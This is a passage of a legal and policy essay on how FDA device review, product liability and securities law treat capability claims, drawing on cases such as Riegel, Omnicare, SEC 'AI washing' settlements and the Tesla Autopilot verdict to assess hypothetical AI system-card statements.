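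Charles Riegel was injured when his doctor inflated a balloon catheter beyond the pressure on its label and it burst in his artery. This device had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA examines evidence of safety and effectiveness. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked his main claims, including those over the catheter's design and labelling. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, reports that premarket approval took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours, compared with 20 for a 510(k) review.

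*Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) concerned alleged false statements to the FDA itself. The agency had refused to clear a set of bone screws for use in the spine. According to the injured patients, a consultant then helped the maker obtain clearance by saying the screws were for arm and leg bones, when the maker really intended to sell them for spinal surgery. The Supreme Court ruled that patients could not sue over fraud on the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job. It also worried that companies would overwhelm the FDA with paperwork to protect themselves from lawsuits.

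| Review route | What the FDA decides | Example | Effect on state claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Whether the evidence shows reasonable safety and effectiveness | Riegel's catheter | Blocks most, but not claims that match federal duties |
| 510(k) clearance | Whether the device is equivalent to an earlier one | Lohr's pacemaker | Generally leaves them open |
| De Novo | Whether controls can make a new low- or moderate-risk device reasonably safe and effective | IDx-DR | The Supreme Court has not decided |

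If IDx-DR missed a patient's retinopathy and she lost her sight, the company could argue that the FDA reviewed its trial and wrote specific requirements for the label, so a jury should not demand a different one. The patient could answer that those requirements cover what makers must test and disclose but leave the design to them. I think the rule's text suggests that she would have the better argument about design and the company the better one about warnings.

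A manufacturer may be liable for breaking its own promises about a device even after the device receives premarket approval. The trial court in *Riegel* found that federal law did not block the claim for breach of an express warranty, though Medtronic later won on that claim for other reasons. A company makes a warranty voluntarily, so the state isn't imposing a requirement by enforcing it. Courts have since disagreed, especially where the warranty repeats what the FDA approved, because a jury that found it false would be contradicting the agency.

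After *Buckman*, a patient with an ordinary negligence claim that federal law does not block can usually still use the company's FDA submissions to show what it knew. However, she can't sue the company for lying to the FDA.

Some developers use contracts to change who pays when a patient is harmed. Sharkey notes that IDx-DR's maker carries malpractice insurance and covers doctors who use the device, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional. By contrast, the developer's software licence in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* left the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care on those matters, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (2026). This lets the licence limit the developer's liability more than it should,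 since a patient has no say in its terms.

### Sharkey's case for using this system as a model

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, wants AI regulation to combine government review before release with product liability afterwards, as drug and medical device regulation does. Her main reason is that neither regulators nor companies know enough about a new technology's risks. Drug trials miss many risks because they test far fewer and less varied people than those who take the drug once it is on sale. Lawsuits then bring out information that regulators can use to change the rules.

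*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) applies this to testing. It argues that developers should not be able to test a model before release, document the tests and then ignore dangers that appear once people use it. It also proposes that courts ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, so that they don't have to trace a particular output to one party's mistake.

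Her most useful idea for capability claims is a preemption test in which a court asks whether the FDA had already considered the evidence of risk that a lawsuit relies on. If it had, federal law should block the suit; otherwise, the suit should proceed. Developers would then have a reason to report evidence of risk, because disclosure could protect them. But *Buckman* makes it harder for injured people to challenge false disclosures, so the agency would have to be good at catching them.

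Sharkey answers two critics. Ryan Abbott fears that strict liability would discourage AI systems that are safer than people, and he would judge an AI's conduct by a negligence standard. Sharkey replies that courts already weigh risks against benefits in most design cases. Choi argues that product liability treats an AI system as an object and neglects the human decisions behind it. Sharkey says plaintiffs could still rely on those decisions, such as how the developer cleaned its training data. Both replies are persuasive, but they support product liability more than advance review.

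Sharkey's proposal is harder to apply to general-purpose models. She quotes Alan Karthikesalingam of Google Health, who says large language models are "quite different" from most of the software the FDA has authorised because they can do many things. She prefers the view of David Peloquin, a health care lawyer, that existing principles would largely carry over. His view seems right for a language model sold to doctors for one task, but it is less convincing for a model with no particular task, because the FDA would not know which trial to demand.

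Another obstacle is that it remains unsettled whether software is a product, since the FDA's decision to regulate it as a device doesn't bind courts hearing injury claims.

### Whether the claims hold up

The best evidence on IDx-DR outside its original trial comes from a German diabetes hospital. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system gave a result for only 63.4% of 875 patients there. Staff could not photograph 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. In the original US trial, it gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whose reference images specialists could grade.

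The German researchers used the system very differently from how the US label describes. They never dilated patients' pupils, whereas 23.6% of people in the US trial needed dilation. They didn't let staff retake images the software had rejected, whereas about a third of US participants needed at least one retry. They also included children and people already treated for eye disease, and used a second camera for some patients. The study therefore shows how much the 96.1% figure depended on the conditions attached to it, not that the company's claim was false. A developer that advertised the figure without those conditions would mislead clinics.

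When the software gave a result, its errors were mostly on the cautious side. In 41.0% of patients it rated the disease as more severe than an eye doctor's examination did, and in 4.8% it rated it as less severe.

The gap was larger for a product that had not gone through FDA review. Epic, an electronic health records company, offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

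At the alert setting examined in the study, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It still raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had or developed sepsis. Epic replied that hospitals must tune the model before they use it. Changing the alert setting would trade missed cases against false alarms but could not improve the score of 0.63, which takes every setting into account. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients might improve it. The study covered one hospital system, and its definition of sepsis may have differed from Epic's, which could explain some of the gap.

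Comparing one reviewed device with one unreviewed device can't show that FDA review makes claims more accurate. Review also misses problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and devices without reported clinical testing were recalled more often. A recall can be a minor software correction, so we can't tell from these figures how many makers had overstated their devices' accuracy.

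Marketing can also depart from what the FDA reviewed. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Enabled Software in and as Medical Devices*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) checked whether companies advertised AI that the clearance documents did not describe. Of 119 devices, they judged 96 consistent, 15 discrepant and 8 debatable. These results are evidence that some companies marketed their devices loosely, but not that the devices were inaccurate.

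### Calling a product something else

A company can avoid review altogether if its product is not legally a medical device. Congress has excluded from the definition of a device software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease, and the FDA chooses not to regulate many other low-risk wellness products. These exemptions give companies a reason to describe a medical function as wellness.

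Whoop, which makes a fitness band, described its daily blood pressure estimates as a wellness feature. In July 2025 the FDA sent the company a warning letter, arguing that blood pressure readings are inherently linked to diagnosing high and low blood pressure and that a wrong reading could be dangerous. Disclaimers did not change the agency's position. Whoop disagreed and kept the feature available.

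In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance, *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, in favour of companies like Whoop. Wearables that estimate blood pressure without piercing the skin can now count as wellness products if the company offers the readings solely for wellness. The company must not present the readings as a substitute for an authorised device or use them to guide treatment, and it should have validated them. The same sensor can therefore be a regulated device or a wellness product, depending largely on what its maker says about it.

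That makes intended-use statements more powerful and easier to abuse. Someone with high blood pressure may rely on the daily number whatever the company calls it. But a company that avoids FDA review gives up the protection from lawsuits that Medtronic had in *Riegel*. An injured user could argue that the company should have foreseen that people would treat a blood pressure reading as medical information.

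Chatbots raise the same issue on a larger scale. Sharkey thinks a product like ChatGPT would fall under FDA oversight if a company sold it to clinicians for diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot that tells users to see a doctor is harder to classify. The 2021 regulation protects companies that merely know about off-label use, but only for devices that may already be sold for some medical use, so a general chatbot would not qualify. If a developer knows that millions of people ask its chatbot for diagnoses, the FDA could perhaps treat that knowledge as evidence of intent, but that would bring an enormous range of software under its oversight.

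### What carries over to general-purpose models

A regulator or court could infer the intended use of almost any AI product from the developer's conduct. Statement A, for example, offers the coding agent for supervised maintenance. But if the developer also builds a scheduling feature that starts long jobs at midnight and approves every step automatically, a regulator or court could conclude that the developer intends unsupervised use.

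The FDA's requirements for IDx-DR would also improve statement B, the claim that the agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The developer would set the target before testing, have outsiders decide what counts as a loss, and publish the uncertainty, the kinds of task tested, and the level of supervision. It could also specify in a change control plan which updates require a new test. A developer could do all this without a government agency, but would be more likely to do it properly if one were checking.

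Statement C fits the system badly because a trial can show whether a device does what its maker offers it for, but the danger in statement C is an ability that the developer doesn't offer. Testing IDx-DR on one yes-or-no question for one group of people took 900 patients. A general-purpose model isn't limited to one group, so a reviewer, like a developer writing capability claims, would have to concentrate on a few abilities and uses.

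Under *Lohr* and *Riegel*, protection from lawsuits depends most on how closely a government agency examined the product's safety. Under Sharkey's test, an AI developer could not block a lawsuit by pointing to the risk summaries it files with California, because no regulator would have weighed the risk and decided that the model was safe enough to release.

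## How securities law treats predictions

Companies often make predictions to investors that turn out wrong, but US securities law rarely holds them liable if the predictions were honest. Courts ask whether the company believed the forecast, what it based the forecast on, and which risks it disclosed with the forecast. These questions suit statement C, which gives a 5% chance that users will find that the imaginary coding agent can break into a well-defended network, because a single outcome can hardly show whether the 5% estimate was right.

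Investors have two main ways to sue:

- **Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933** covers the registration statement, the document a company must file before it sells securities to the public. A buyer can sue over an important false statement or misleading omission without proving that the company was dishonest or even careless. The company's liability is nearly strict, though it can still defend itself by showing that the buyer knew the truth or that something else caused the loss.
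- **Rule 10b-5**, issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers false or misleading statements in connection with any purchase or sale of securities. The investor must prove that the company meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless.

Suppose statement B, the developer's claim about how rarely its agent destroys data, is false. If the claim is in a registration statement, shareholders who bought in that offering don't need to show that anyone knew it was false, but they do need to show this if an executive made the claim in an interview. Legislators could copy this distinction for AI by making developers strictly liable for factual claims in a system card and applying a more lenient standard to claims made elsewhere.

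### Opinions that imply a basis

The leading case on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing home residents, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later sued over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11.

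The court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It gave the example of a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor has already released a sharper one, her statement is false even if she doesn't know about it. If she instead says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, her statement is still true, because she does believe it.

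An opinion can still make a company liable in three ways, and each could apply to statement C:

- The speaker doesn't hold the opinion. The developer publishes 5%, but its own forecasters agreed on 30%.
- The opinion contains a false fact. The developer says it sees a 5% chance "because outside experts failed in 200 attempts", but the experts made only 20.
- The company leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion, and the omission misleads a reasonable reader. An investor who reads that a company believes it is obeying the law expects it to have made some legal inquiry. Someone who reads statement C would expect the developer to have tested the agent on networks.

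The third way is the most useful for AI because the court examines how the developer arrived at its number, as it would for negligent misrepresentation. But the claimant must identify particular facts that the developer left out, and a company may omit some contrary evidence. In the court's example, a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved. Similarly, the developer could publish 5% without reporting that one junior tester would have said 20%, but it could not leave out a report from its head of security that the agent had already broken into a well-defended network.

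The court added that a precise opinion suggests more research than a vague one. A chief executive who believes she has 1.3 million televisions in a warehouse has presumably checked more carefully than one who believes she has enough. By the same reasoning, "5%" implies more work than "low", so the developer has another reason to give a range, or at least to call its figure a rough judgement. The court said companies could similarly avoid liability by disclosing the basis for an opinion or making clear how tentative it is.

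Justice Scalia agreed that a mistaken opinion is not a false statement of fact, but he thought the majority read too much into the words "we believe". He argued that people who rely on an expert's opinion also rely on the expert's judgement of how much research is enough. If a developer sincerely believed that one afternoon of testing was enough, Scalia would not call its opinion about the model misleading, but the majority would if a reasonable reader expected more testing. The majority's approach is better for AI because outsiders usually can't inspect a developer's tests. Its weakness is that experts don't yet agree on how much testing a reader should expect.

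### The safe harbour

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, a company that makes a forward-looking statement is not liable to investors if any one of these conditions is met:

1. The company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ materially.
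2. The statement was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to matter to a reasonable investor.
3. The investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. If a company made the statement, the investor must prove that an executive officer made or approved it with that knowledge.

The third condition favors companies heavily. Shareholders would lose if the developer's engineers knew that 5% was far too low but the executive who approved the system card didn't, even if the executive was reckless not to ask. A similar rule for AI should count what the testing team knew, because otherwise developers would gain by keeping bad results from their executives.

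Since any one condition is enough, a company with good warnings seems to be protected even if it knew its forecast was false. Some courts have narrowed this protection by refusing to treat a warning as meaningful if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

Congress also limited the safe harbour to companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and certain people connected with them, such as officers and employees. It doesn't apply to initial public offerings, tender offers (public bids for a company's shares) or financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules. For three years after certain convictions or official findings of securities fraud, a company also loses protection for forecasts about its business.

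The exclusion for initial public offerings makes sense because investors have had less chance to compare a new company's forecasts with its results. An AI rule could similarly give a developer less protection for its first model of a new kind than for its fifth. It could also withdraw protection for a few years from a developer that had made false claims.

Statement C might not qualify for the existing safe harbour. The definition of a forward-looking statement covers financial projections, management's plans for products, and the assumptions behind them. "We will release the agent in May" is a plan for a product. A forecast of what users will discover could qualify as an assumption behind a sales forecast, but it is not itself a plan or a financial projection. An AI law would need its own definition that covers predictions about a model's abilities and failures.

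The safe harbour applies only to private suits under the securities laws, and a matching section of the U.S. Code covers suits under the 1933 Act. The SEC can still bring a case over a forecast that shareholders cannot sue over. The hospital can also sue the developer for negligence over the criminal's use of the agent to attack its network, and the safe harbour is no defence to that claim.

### Specific warnings and boilerplate

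The safe harbour often depends on whether a company's warnings count as "meaningful". In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), investors sued a medical products company that had missed its forecasts, complaining that its warnings had not mentioned the problems responsible. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Seventh Circuit held that, unless the company had named the very risk that materialised, the court could not judge the warnings until the investors had seen internal documents. Some commentators feared that companies would stop publishing forecasts. About two years later, Paul, Weiss wrote that fears of the safe harbour's demise had not come true.

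It would be unfair to require a company to guess exactly what will go wrong. A better question is whether it named the main risks that it faced when it made the forecast. For an AI model, a quick check is whether another developer could paste the warning into its own system card without changing a word. Here are four warnings that could accompany statement C:

| Warning | Is it meaningful? |
|---|---|
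| "AI systems may behave unexpectedly, and actual results may differ." | No. It applies to every model ever released. |
| "The agent may be better at hacking than we expect." | Barely. It names the risk but not what would make the forecast wrong. |
| "We spent at most $500 on computing per attempt and did not retrain the agent. Users who do more may succeed where we failed." | Yes. A reader can see which conditions the forecast depends on. |
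| The same warning, when a tester who spent $2,000 has already broken into a well-defended network | No. The developer is presenting a known result as a possibility. |

According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), SEC staff generally consider it misleading for a company to project only favourable items, such as sales without any measure of profit. If a company bases a projection on past results, the staff expect it to show those results at least as prominently as the projection. A developer following the same rules could not forecast improvements in its agent's programming ability while omitting a related forecast about hacking. It would also have to show its test results at least as prominently as any forecast based on them.

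### Silence, half-truths and updates

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel that would take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

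Investors argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the limit as a known threat to its business. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that breaking such a disclosure rule is not enough for a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule on false and misleading statements. The investors had to identify something Macquarie said that its silence made misleading. SCOTUSblog recounts that the court illustrated the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents would be a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert would be a half-truth.

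A similar rule for AI would favour developers that say very little. The developer could leave statement C out of its system card without being liable for that omission alone. It would be liable for a half-truth if it wrote that the agent had "passed extensive security testing" but omitted that the agent had broken into two of the test networks.

Section 11 is stricter, because investors can also sue when a registration statement omits a fact that the law required the company to include. This is the better approach for dangerous abilities. A law could list the few abilities that every system card must address and make the developer liable for leaving one out. California's SB 53 does part of this, but only the state can enforce it.

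Courts disagree about whether a company must update a forecast that was reasonable when made. The 1995 Act provides only that its safe harbour creates no such duty. The Seventh Circuit has rejected a duty to update, while the Second and Third Circuits have recognised one in narrow circumstances. Courts more readily require a company to correct a statement that it later learns was false from the start.

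Suppose that three months after release, a researcher shows that the agent can break into well-defended networks. The 5% forecast was reasonable at first, but it is now badly out of date, and new customers are still reading it. The argument for a duty to update is stronger here than for a profit forecast. Investors can see from later results and share prices that a profit forecast has gone wrong, but a clinic has no such signal about an AI model. The developer can also easily change a web page. An AI rule could require the developer to update a published forecast whenever it learns something that would substantially change it, for as long as it offers the model.

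### Cases about AI claims

The SEC's early AI cases concerned facts that companies could have checked, not forecasts. In March 2024, the agency announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over claims that they used AI in ways they did not (SEC, 2024). Delphia had said it used collective data to train an AI that made predictions about companies, according to Kramer Levin's *SEC Takes Action Against AI Washing*. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the charges.

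Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) settled charges that Presto had misled investors about the product. Presto had not disclosed that, for a time, another company owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit Presto had deployed, according to *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025). Presto later switched to its own technology and said that this eliminated the need for human order taking, but the SEC found that most orders still needed human help. Presto's claim about human order taking is much like the capability claims in a system card, and the company could have checked it by counting the orders that needed help.

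The charges included a violation of section 17(a)(2) of the 1933 Act, according to NYU Law's database of SEC cases. The SEC can prove such a violation by showing carelessness, without evidence of intent to deceive. *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) reports that the settlement involved no money. Penalties this small are unlikely to worry a large AI developer.

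The investor suit against Apple is closer to a dispute over a forecast. In June 2024, Apple previewed two upgrades that would let its Siri assistant use personal context and understand what was on the screen. Apple was still working on both in February 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). The lead plaintiff, the National Pension Service, filed a complaint in January 2026. It alleges that Apple promised the features for autumn 2024 when it barely had a working prototype, and showed them in video mock-ups of technology that did not exist, according to *Apple, Inc*, a page by the plaintiff's lawyers, Kessler Topaz. The suit also accuses Apple of misrepresenting its compliance with a court order about its App Store.

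On 25 February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. According to 9to5Mac, the company argued that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected. Both sides have finished their written arguments on that request, and the judge does not appear to have ruled.

The launch date in Apple's announcement is a plan for a product, so the safe harbour may protect it. The demonstration implied that the product could already do what the audience saw, and if the investors can prove that it could not, Apple will have more trouble calling the demonstration a forecast. An AI developer that shows its agent completing a task on stage makes the same kind of claim about the present. Tesla's investors have also sued over promises about what its driving software would be able to do.

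iPhone buyers sued separately over Apple's marketing of the delayed features. In July 2026 a judge approved a $250 million settlement that could pay up to $95 per device, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Apple Siri settlement*. A settlement doesn't show that Apple's claims were false. But it is more than 600 times the combined penalties for Delphia and Global Predictions, which suggests that promises to millions of customers can create much greater liability than the SEC's cases so far.

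### Whether liability silences companies

Omnicare argued that companies would stop publishing opinions if they could be held liable for the basis of those opinions. The Supreme Court saw no sign of this. Companies were already liable for misleading facts in registration statements and still published facts, and sellers have strong commercial reasons to talk about what they sell. This argument is good for favourable claims but much weaker for statement C, because few customers will be attracted by the possibility that an agent might break into networks.

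Early evidence on the safe harbour is mixed. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* reports the SEC's observation that companies did not use it to provide more or better forecasts, and attributes this partly to a lack of guidance from courts. But Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found an increase among 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*. In the first year after the 1995 Act, more of these companies forecast their sales and earnings, and they issued more forecasts on average. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued, as one would expect if fear of lawsuits had discouraged forecasts. However, the study compares forecasts before and after the Act in fast-changing industries, so the Act may not explain all of the increase.

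*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined companies involved in 827 class actions filed over their disclosures between 1996 and 2005. The companies gave investors less information after the lawsuits, even though the safe harbour was already in force. The lawsuits may not fully explain this change, because shareholders usually sue after bad news, and a company whose business has just become harder to predict might publish fewer forecasts anyway.

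Two later studies avoid some of this difficulty by using legal changes that individual companies did not choose. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) examined state laws that made it harder to bring derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. After states passed these laws, companies issued more earnings forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results. This supports the view that liability discourages companies from disclosing information.

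Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*. They compared companies whose risk of securities lawsuits changed because of legal events with other companies. Companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when the risk fell and more when it rose, and the effect was concentrated in forecasts of bad news.

The type of lawsuit may explain much of this disagreement. In a securities class action, a company can reduce what it owes by announcing bad news early. If the news will cut the share price by $5 and investors buy a million shares a day without knowing it, each day of delay could increase their losses by as much as $5 million. In a derivative suit, which is often about how directors ran the company, early disclosure does less to reduce liability and may give shareholders more to complain about.

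An AI developer's position is closer to the second situation. Publishing statement C might prompt the hospital to improve its defences, but it doesn't end the developer's liability to the hospital, and it gives the hospital evidence that the developer foresaw the risk. I therefore expect liability to discourage forecasts like statement C, unless developers are also liable for staying silent or have a safe harbour designed for AI. But I am inferring this from the four studies of financial disclosure, none of which examined warnings about product safety.

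### Investors and injured strangers

Securities law deals with financial losses, which market prices help to measure. If an investor pays $40 for a share in a public offering and still holds it at $25 when she sues, she can recover at most $15, minus any part of the drop that the company can show had another cause. But no market price measures how much a patient suffers when an attack on a hospital delays her operation.

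Investors can also sue over a false statement they never read. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let courts presume that investors relied on a company's public statements when they bought at the market price, because in an efficient market the price reflects those statements. A system card has no similar effect on an injured stranger, such as a patient, because an error in the card did not make them overpay for anything.

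The most important difference is that investors chose to buy. An investor who reads a specific warning can pay less for the shares, buy fewer or stay away, so it is fair for the warning to limit what she can recover. A company that buys the coding agent after reading statement C is in a similar position, but the hospital never had that choice. If a stranger such as the hospital sues, an honest and well-founded forecast should protect the developer against an accusation of lying, but not against one of negligence.

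## Tesla's Autopilot claims before courts and regulators

Crash victims, a state regulator, investors and car buyers have challenged Tesla's claims about its driver-assistance features, each under a different body of law. A Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash, and California found two of Tesla's product names misleading. Tesla won the investors' case, and the buyers' case continues.

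### What Tesla advertised and what its manual said

In the 2019 Model S, Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a "Level 2" system, meaning the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling in the crash case by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, collects earlier claims by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk.

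Some of Tesla's claims were about what its cars could already do. Tesla told viewers of a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". It had staged parts of the commercial, and one of its cars crashed during filming. In September 2016 Musk said the radar would detect anything dense in the car's path, even "an alien spaceship", and that with Autosteer on, the car could most likely brake to a complete stop. A month later he said that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers.

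Other claims were forecasts. In 2017 Musk predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. Two days before the crash, he said he would be shocked if, by the following year, human intervention did not make driving less safe. The court's order describes these later remarks as a claim that Autopilot needed no driver monitoring, but it quotes Musk as expecting the car to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least six more months.

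The owner's manual was far more cautious. It said Autosteer was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver" and that automatic emergency braking "is not designed to avoid a collision." Yet Tesla let drivers turn Autopilot on where the manual told them not to, including on two-lane county roads. Like statement A on the imaginary system card, the manual stated an intended use that the product's design did not enforce.

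### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home on a rural two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's top speed on such roads was 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

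In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use.

McGee admitted that watching the road was his job, but he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes.

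### How the marketing became evidence

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo made four claims against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. She also dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and there was no evidence that either victim had heard Tesla's statements. Only the design defect and failure to warn claims went to trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*.

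The dismissed claim shows how little the promise effect may offer a bystander. A California judge was more receptive in the case of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who died in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his family's pickup. According to *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Singleton Schreiber, in March 2025 she let a jury decide whether Musk had made fraudulent statements that led the driver to believe the car could drive itself. That claim was for fraud, which can reach further than negligent misrepresentation, and it depended on what the driver believed. In Florida there was no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's statements, and he didn't think they had influenced his purchase.

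In the Florida case, Bloom still considered Tesla's marketing in deciding whether Tesla had a duty to warn. Manufacturers need not warn of obvious dangers, and Tesla argued that every driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought the right question was whether it was obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She held that, given what Tesla and Musk had said, a jury could find that this danger was not obvious to the average consumer. Because the test is objective, it did not matter whether McGee had heard the claims himself.

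Tesla's warnings did not end the case either. Messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but Bloom treated them as instructions rather than warnings because they mentioned no risk of injury or death. She found that the manual's warnings appeared accurate and clear. McGee had not read them, which would usually defeat a failure-to-warn claim in Florida. But the manual was electronic, and an expert for the plaintiffs said its warnings were hard to find, so Bloom left the jury to decide whether Tesla was at fault for McGee not reading them.

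Tesla's public statements also helped the plaintiffs seek punitive damages. Bloom cited statements that "arguably misrepresented the risk and limitations" of Autopilot. She also cited Tesla's refusal to follow the National Transportation Safety Board's 2017 recommendation to confine Autopilot to suitable roads.

At that stage Bloom had to view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so none of this was a finding that Tesla's claims were false. She also criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking Musk's words out of context, calling this "misleading" and "manipulative", according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict*.

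### What the jury decided

On 1 August 2025, the jury found that a defect in the car was a legal cause of the harm, and that McGee's negligence was too. It put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett reports that it awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla's share was therefore:

33% × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million

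The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. Punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. McGee's misuse cut Tesla's share of the compensatory damages by two-thirds but did not free the company from liability. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

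Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued in closing that Tesla's choice of the name "Autopilot" showed it was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that, after Bloom upheld the verdict, he expressed relief that Tesla's "misrepresentations of Autopilot's capabilities" had finally had consequences. But the misrepresentation claim never reached the jury. The marketing may well have influenced the punitive award, though the reported findings don't identify any statement as false.

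Tesla's supporters also draw broad conclusions from the verdict. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the jury agreed with the plaintiffs that the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. But the jury may have accepted only one of these arguments, or only the argument about warnings. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial if the evidence failed to support any one of the theories put to the jury, which suggests that the verdict does not reveal which theory the jury accepted.

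### The ruling in February 2026 and the appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame, that Tesla's warnings were extensive and that the jury should not have heard Musk's statements. Bloom refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). The verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla had won two Autopilot trials before California state juries in 2023.

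Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber and three other business groups argue that the missing features were not standard in 2019, and that under Florida law a design is judged by what was known and possible when the product was made. This argument is weakest for the block on unsuitable roads, since the plaintiffs had evidence that General Motors already used one in its Super Cruise system. It is stronger for automatic braking. The groups say the plaintiffs identified no 2019 car that would have prevented the crash, and that more sensitive brakes might stop for nonexistent hazards and cause other collisions.

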